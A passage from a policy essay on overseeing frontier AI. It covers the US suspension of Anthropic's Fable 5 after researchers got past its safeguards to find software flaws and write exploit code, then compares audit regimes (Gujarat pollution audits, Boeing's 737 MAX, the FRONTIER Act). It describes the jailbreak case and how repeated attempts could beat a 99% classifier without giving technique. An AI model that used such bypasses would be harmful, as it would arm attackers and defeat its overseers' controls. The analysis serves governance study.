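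The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

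#### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the export order was a last resort after the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused.

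Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the American government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

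Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on eight older and weaker models from three companies, and all of them could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. This is strong evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The tests are weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because a technique that reveals a minor flaw might also work for a serious one, in which case Fable 5's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it was again judging its own product, and the government did not publish evidence that would let anyone else check.

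Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. But according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, so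 its concern about cyber abilities extended beyond Anthropic. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether it was treating the two companies consistently.

#### How the suspension ended

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

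A patient attacker can get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic has other safeguards, such as searching for patterns of misuse, and says that the few answers that get past the classifier may lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming.

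In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing models. It offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls contains no criteria for restoring them and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

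With the order, someone other than the developer had judged a model and could enforce the decision, which no state law or voluntary agreement had achieved. But the government's criterion was as unclear to outsiders as Anthropic's own. Before the launch, no rule specified what kind of bypass would lead to a recall.

Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale could have given both sides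 specific criteria to argue about in June, but companies whose models may be recalled are writing it.

The suspension has also put more pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary testing arrangement, because a developer that declines to show its model to the government now has to consider that the government might shut the model down. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer refused to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

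### Who does each job under the different rules

| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who judges the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | The company, within broad legal duties | The company | The company; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York |
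| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent experts wrote the code; each company sets its own acceptable risk | The company, usually with outside evaluators | The company, then the European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if higher); possible withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | The company | The company, with an auditor it hires | The auditor, reporting to a committee of the company's board | No penalty |
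| June 2026 executive order | Government agencies, in secret | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | The director of the NSA | No ban; early government access, if the developer agrees |
| Order against Fable 5 | No published standard | Amazon found the bypass; the government says it made its own assessment | The Commerce Department | Loss of access for all users for 18 days, under threat of prosecution |

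## Independent auditors: the proposals and the record of other industries

In an audit, an independent body checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Companies in many other industries also choose and pay their auditors, and in one of those industries researchers have measured how this affects the results.

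### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions. The auditors visit three times a year and send their report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, nobody may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose the right to work as an auditor. However, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

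In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether a different auditing system would produce more honest reports. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

To find out how honest the old audits were, they sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A made-up reading in that range meets the limit without being suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings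 as within the limit.

Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This gap is further evidence that many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
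- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new rules, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from 29% to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

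The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme polluters, so honest reports gave those plants the most reason to cut emissions.

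The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win the next contract, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for honest work.

AI developers likewise choose most of their outside assessors. In Gujarat, somebody other than the company set a numerical limit, which is mostly not the case in AI, but the limit did not prevent false reports.

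The comparison is weaker in other ways. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same thing with the same instrument. But two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model because one put more effort into elicitation, so a different result on re-testing would not prove that the first tester was dishonest. There is also no evidence that AI assessors invent results, and METR depends on companies for access, not for payment. Random assignment would relieve the pressure created by dependence on access too, since a company could not shut out an assessor that somebody else had chosen.

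### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid and managed the engineers who represented the FAA at the company. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading.

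In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

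Boeing also had money at stake in the FAA's decision about pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before they could fly the MAX.

The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The FAA had the power to refuse a certificate but failed to stop a dangerous design, partly because it depended on Boeing for information.

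A panel advising the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and had helped to make American aviation extremely safe. Congress kept the system, but that December it passed a law giving the FAA a say over who may represent the agency and penalising managers who interfere with those representatives.

Boeing's representatives were more like the safety teams inside AI companies than like METR or Apollo Research. They knew the product well, worked under a commercial deadline, and had information that did not reach the regulator. But they had a formal duty to the FAA and detailed safety rules that the agency had written. An AI developer's testers normally answer only to the company and apply its rules, so the usual arrangement in AI is weaker in this respect than the one that failed at Boeing.

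The comparison is less useful for setting a standard. The FAA could draw on decades of accident investigations, and engineers know how a wing behaves under load. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI model will behave in untested situations.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system of professional auditors for the leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The other contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

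The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released, as the attack on Hugging Face later showed. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would check the company's factual claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also choose their own measures and criteria, so the developer would have much less control over what counts as a pass.

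Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an audit can establish. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

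The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one. They also limit what anyone should conclude from a good audit today, because an auditor at the lower levels could still miss deliberate deception.

Under the proposal, auditors would see models' inner workings, training processes, governance records and how developers divide their computing power, and would interview staff. Anthropic's most open arrangement so far fell short of this because the company cancelled METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, so developers could not use a verdict on one version of a model to vouch for a much-altered successor.

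To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from an AI company. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to the usual model, in which the audited company pays the auditor, but do not require any particular one. The Gujarat trial suggests that this omission is a serious weakness, because the old system there had many safeguards but still let the plant choose and pay its auditor.

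### What financial audit adds

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. Congress created that body in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines, as Duflo and colleagues note. Three former heads of the financial regulator also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

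Financial audit is good evidence that a company can show its secrets to outsiders who then publish only a conclusion. Its record on independence is less encouraging, because the rules became strict only after large frauds and left the basic conflict of interest in place, with companies still paying their own auditors.

An accountant also has two advantages that an AI auditor would lack. Someone other than the client wrote the accounting rules, and the accountant can compare the client's books with records held by banks and customers. In AI, nearly all the records belong to the company. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. Apollo Research's request for a log of what developers observe during training would partly meet this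 need. Without such a log, an auditor who arrives after a training run has to rely on what staff remember and what they chose to keep.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn a similar idea into federal law. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. In early September, LegiScan's legislative database entry *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. OpenAI backed parts of it later that month, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

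Under the bill, a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

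The Commerce Department would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if companies the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

Suppose a verifier found that a company's monitors missed a tenth of its internal agents. The bill would give the verifier access to the systems, staff and unredacted records it reasonably needed to establish this. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so executives could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving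 the report, the company would have to publish a redacted version and explain the redactions, but the government could read the full text.

This would address a problem that the Belfer Center's researchers documented, the shortage of public responses to serious findings. The bill does not directly order a company to carry out each recommendation, but it tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, but would have to state the criteria for lifting the suspension. The government stated no such criteria when it suspended Fable 5.

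A company that violated its duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Withholding records for a month could therefore cost a company about $30 million.

The company would still choose its verifier from those with a licence, and presumably pay it.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
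|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Unsettled, but with terms that prevent shopping around | The company, from a licensed group |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Unsettled; alternatives to company payment wanted | Presumably the company |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | A body that oversees auditors | The government can order another assessment |
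| Who sets the standard | The regulator | The regulator | Auditors, drawing on company policy, law and best practice | The bill sets a general test, which the verifier applies |

The bill allows the government to order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which resembles Gujarat's re-checks. But Duflo and colleagues expected re-checks without random assignment to give weak incentives. The bill could adopt more of the Gujarat system quite easily, because it already requires large developers to pay the Commerce Department a registration fee. A similar levy could pay for verifiers that the department assigned.

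The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. However, the threat of a lawsuit is one reason for accountants to be careful, and for verifiers only the possible loss of a licence would replace it.

### Regulatory markets

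The FRONTIER Act borrows from an idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it in 2019. Under their proposal, a government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

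Competition could improve the tests, because a verifier that found a faster way to detect a dangerous capability would win customers. But competition could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat, where plants could buy a clean report for less than the cost of an honest one. To counter this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government measure outcomes and punish private regulators that let them get worse.

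Judging verifiers by outcomes works better for self-driving cars than for frontier AI. If cars overseen by one verifier crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the government will have the figures within months. But it can't wait for two or three AI catastrophes to learn which verifier was too lenient. Suppose a lenient verifier allows a 2% yearly chance of disaster and a strict one allows 0.2%. The lenient verifier would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record over five years (0.98⁵), so a clean record would be weak evidence of its quality. The government would have to judge verifiers on near misses, re-checks and the quality of their work, which requires expertise of its own.

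### Audits against a weak standard

An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework gives the company a reason to promise little. To pass such an audit, xAI could drop its numerical limit on dishonesty. Similarly, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, but the House committee concluded that the rules themselves were inadequate.

To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge the framework itself, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for its contents. This improves on auditing compliance alone. But the bill defines adequate protection very broadly, as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

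A verifier might expect a model to bring $500 billion in benefits and weigh that against the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the verifier put the chance of disaster at 2%, for an expected loss of $200 billion, and fail at 6%, for an expected loss of $600 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 6% one, so the verifier would have as much room for judgement as the developer has today, though unlike the developer it would not be selling the model.

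### Standards that go out of date

Dean Ball objects to technical standards in legislation because he thinks AI changes too fast for them. That objection applies less to this bill than to a law that prescribed particular tests. Ball contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which proposes standard procedures but leaves auditors free to choose their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank he listed as his affiliation, supports the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praising it for licensing organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also argues that "freezing" rules in place will not work.

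Under the bill, a verifier's plan must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the government must revoke the verifier's licence if those methods become obsolete. A biology test on which models already score near the maximum could then be dropped without a new act of Congress.

This flexibility would make companies harder to compare, because their verifiers could use different tests. Commerce could reduce the problem by requiring all verifiers to report a few common measurements in addition to using their own methods, and the bill lets it set minimum requirements for assessments.

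### Too few auditors, from too small a circle

Gujarat's experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can run a serious assessment of a frontier model, and many of their staff know one another and the people they assess. Several of these organisations, and some of Anthropic's early leaders and funders, have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Critics can therefore suspect these auditors of being too lenient with people they know or of overestimating the risk of catastrophe.

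Auditors with the same assumptions may overlook the same things. Shared beliefs do not make their findings wrong, however, and people who worry about a danger have often been the only ones willing to study it. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, and partnerships that bring in specialists from other fields. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

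Large accounting and consulting firms could add staff quickly, but they have conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, sells AI services. A specialist verifier with no other customers would depend on AI companies for its entire income, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's demand for independence from the industry. Paying verifiers from a common fund would reduce that conflict, but it would not create expertise. In the early years, regulators would probably have to choose between a few well-qualified auditors with close ties to the industry and a larger number who were still learning the work.

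### The danger to companies' secrets

An auditor with deep access could leak a training method to a competitor or a dangerous biological test to the public. An auditor who worked for several companies would also be an attractive target for spies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the draft that preceded the July bill.

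Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, or have an AI system summarise records that outsiders may not see. The bill lets companies impose narrow security rules on verifiers and exempts the reports they give the government from public records requests.

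These precautions cannot remove the risk, and a leak could do much more harm than a leak of a company's accounts, because nobody can recall a stolen model. But most of what an auditor needs to know, such as whether a monitor was switched on or who approved a release, would be of little use to a thief, and auditors can check it without a copy of the model. The case for secrecy is strong for model weights and the details of weapons tests, and companies could protect those strictly while opening the rest of their records.
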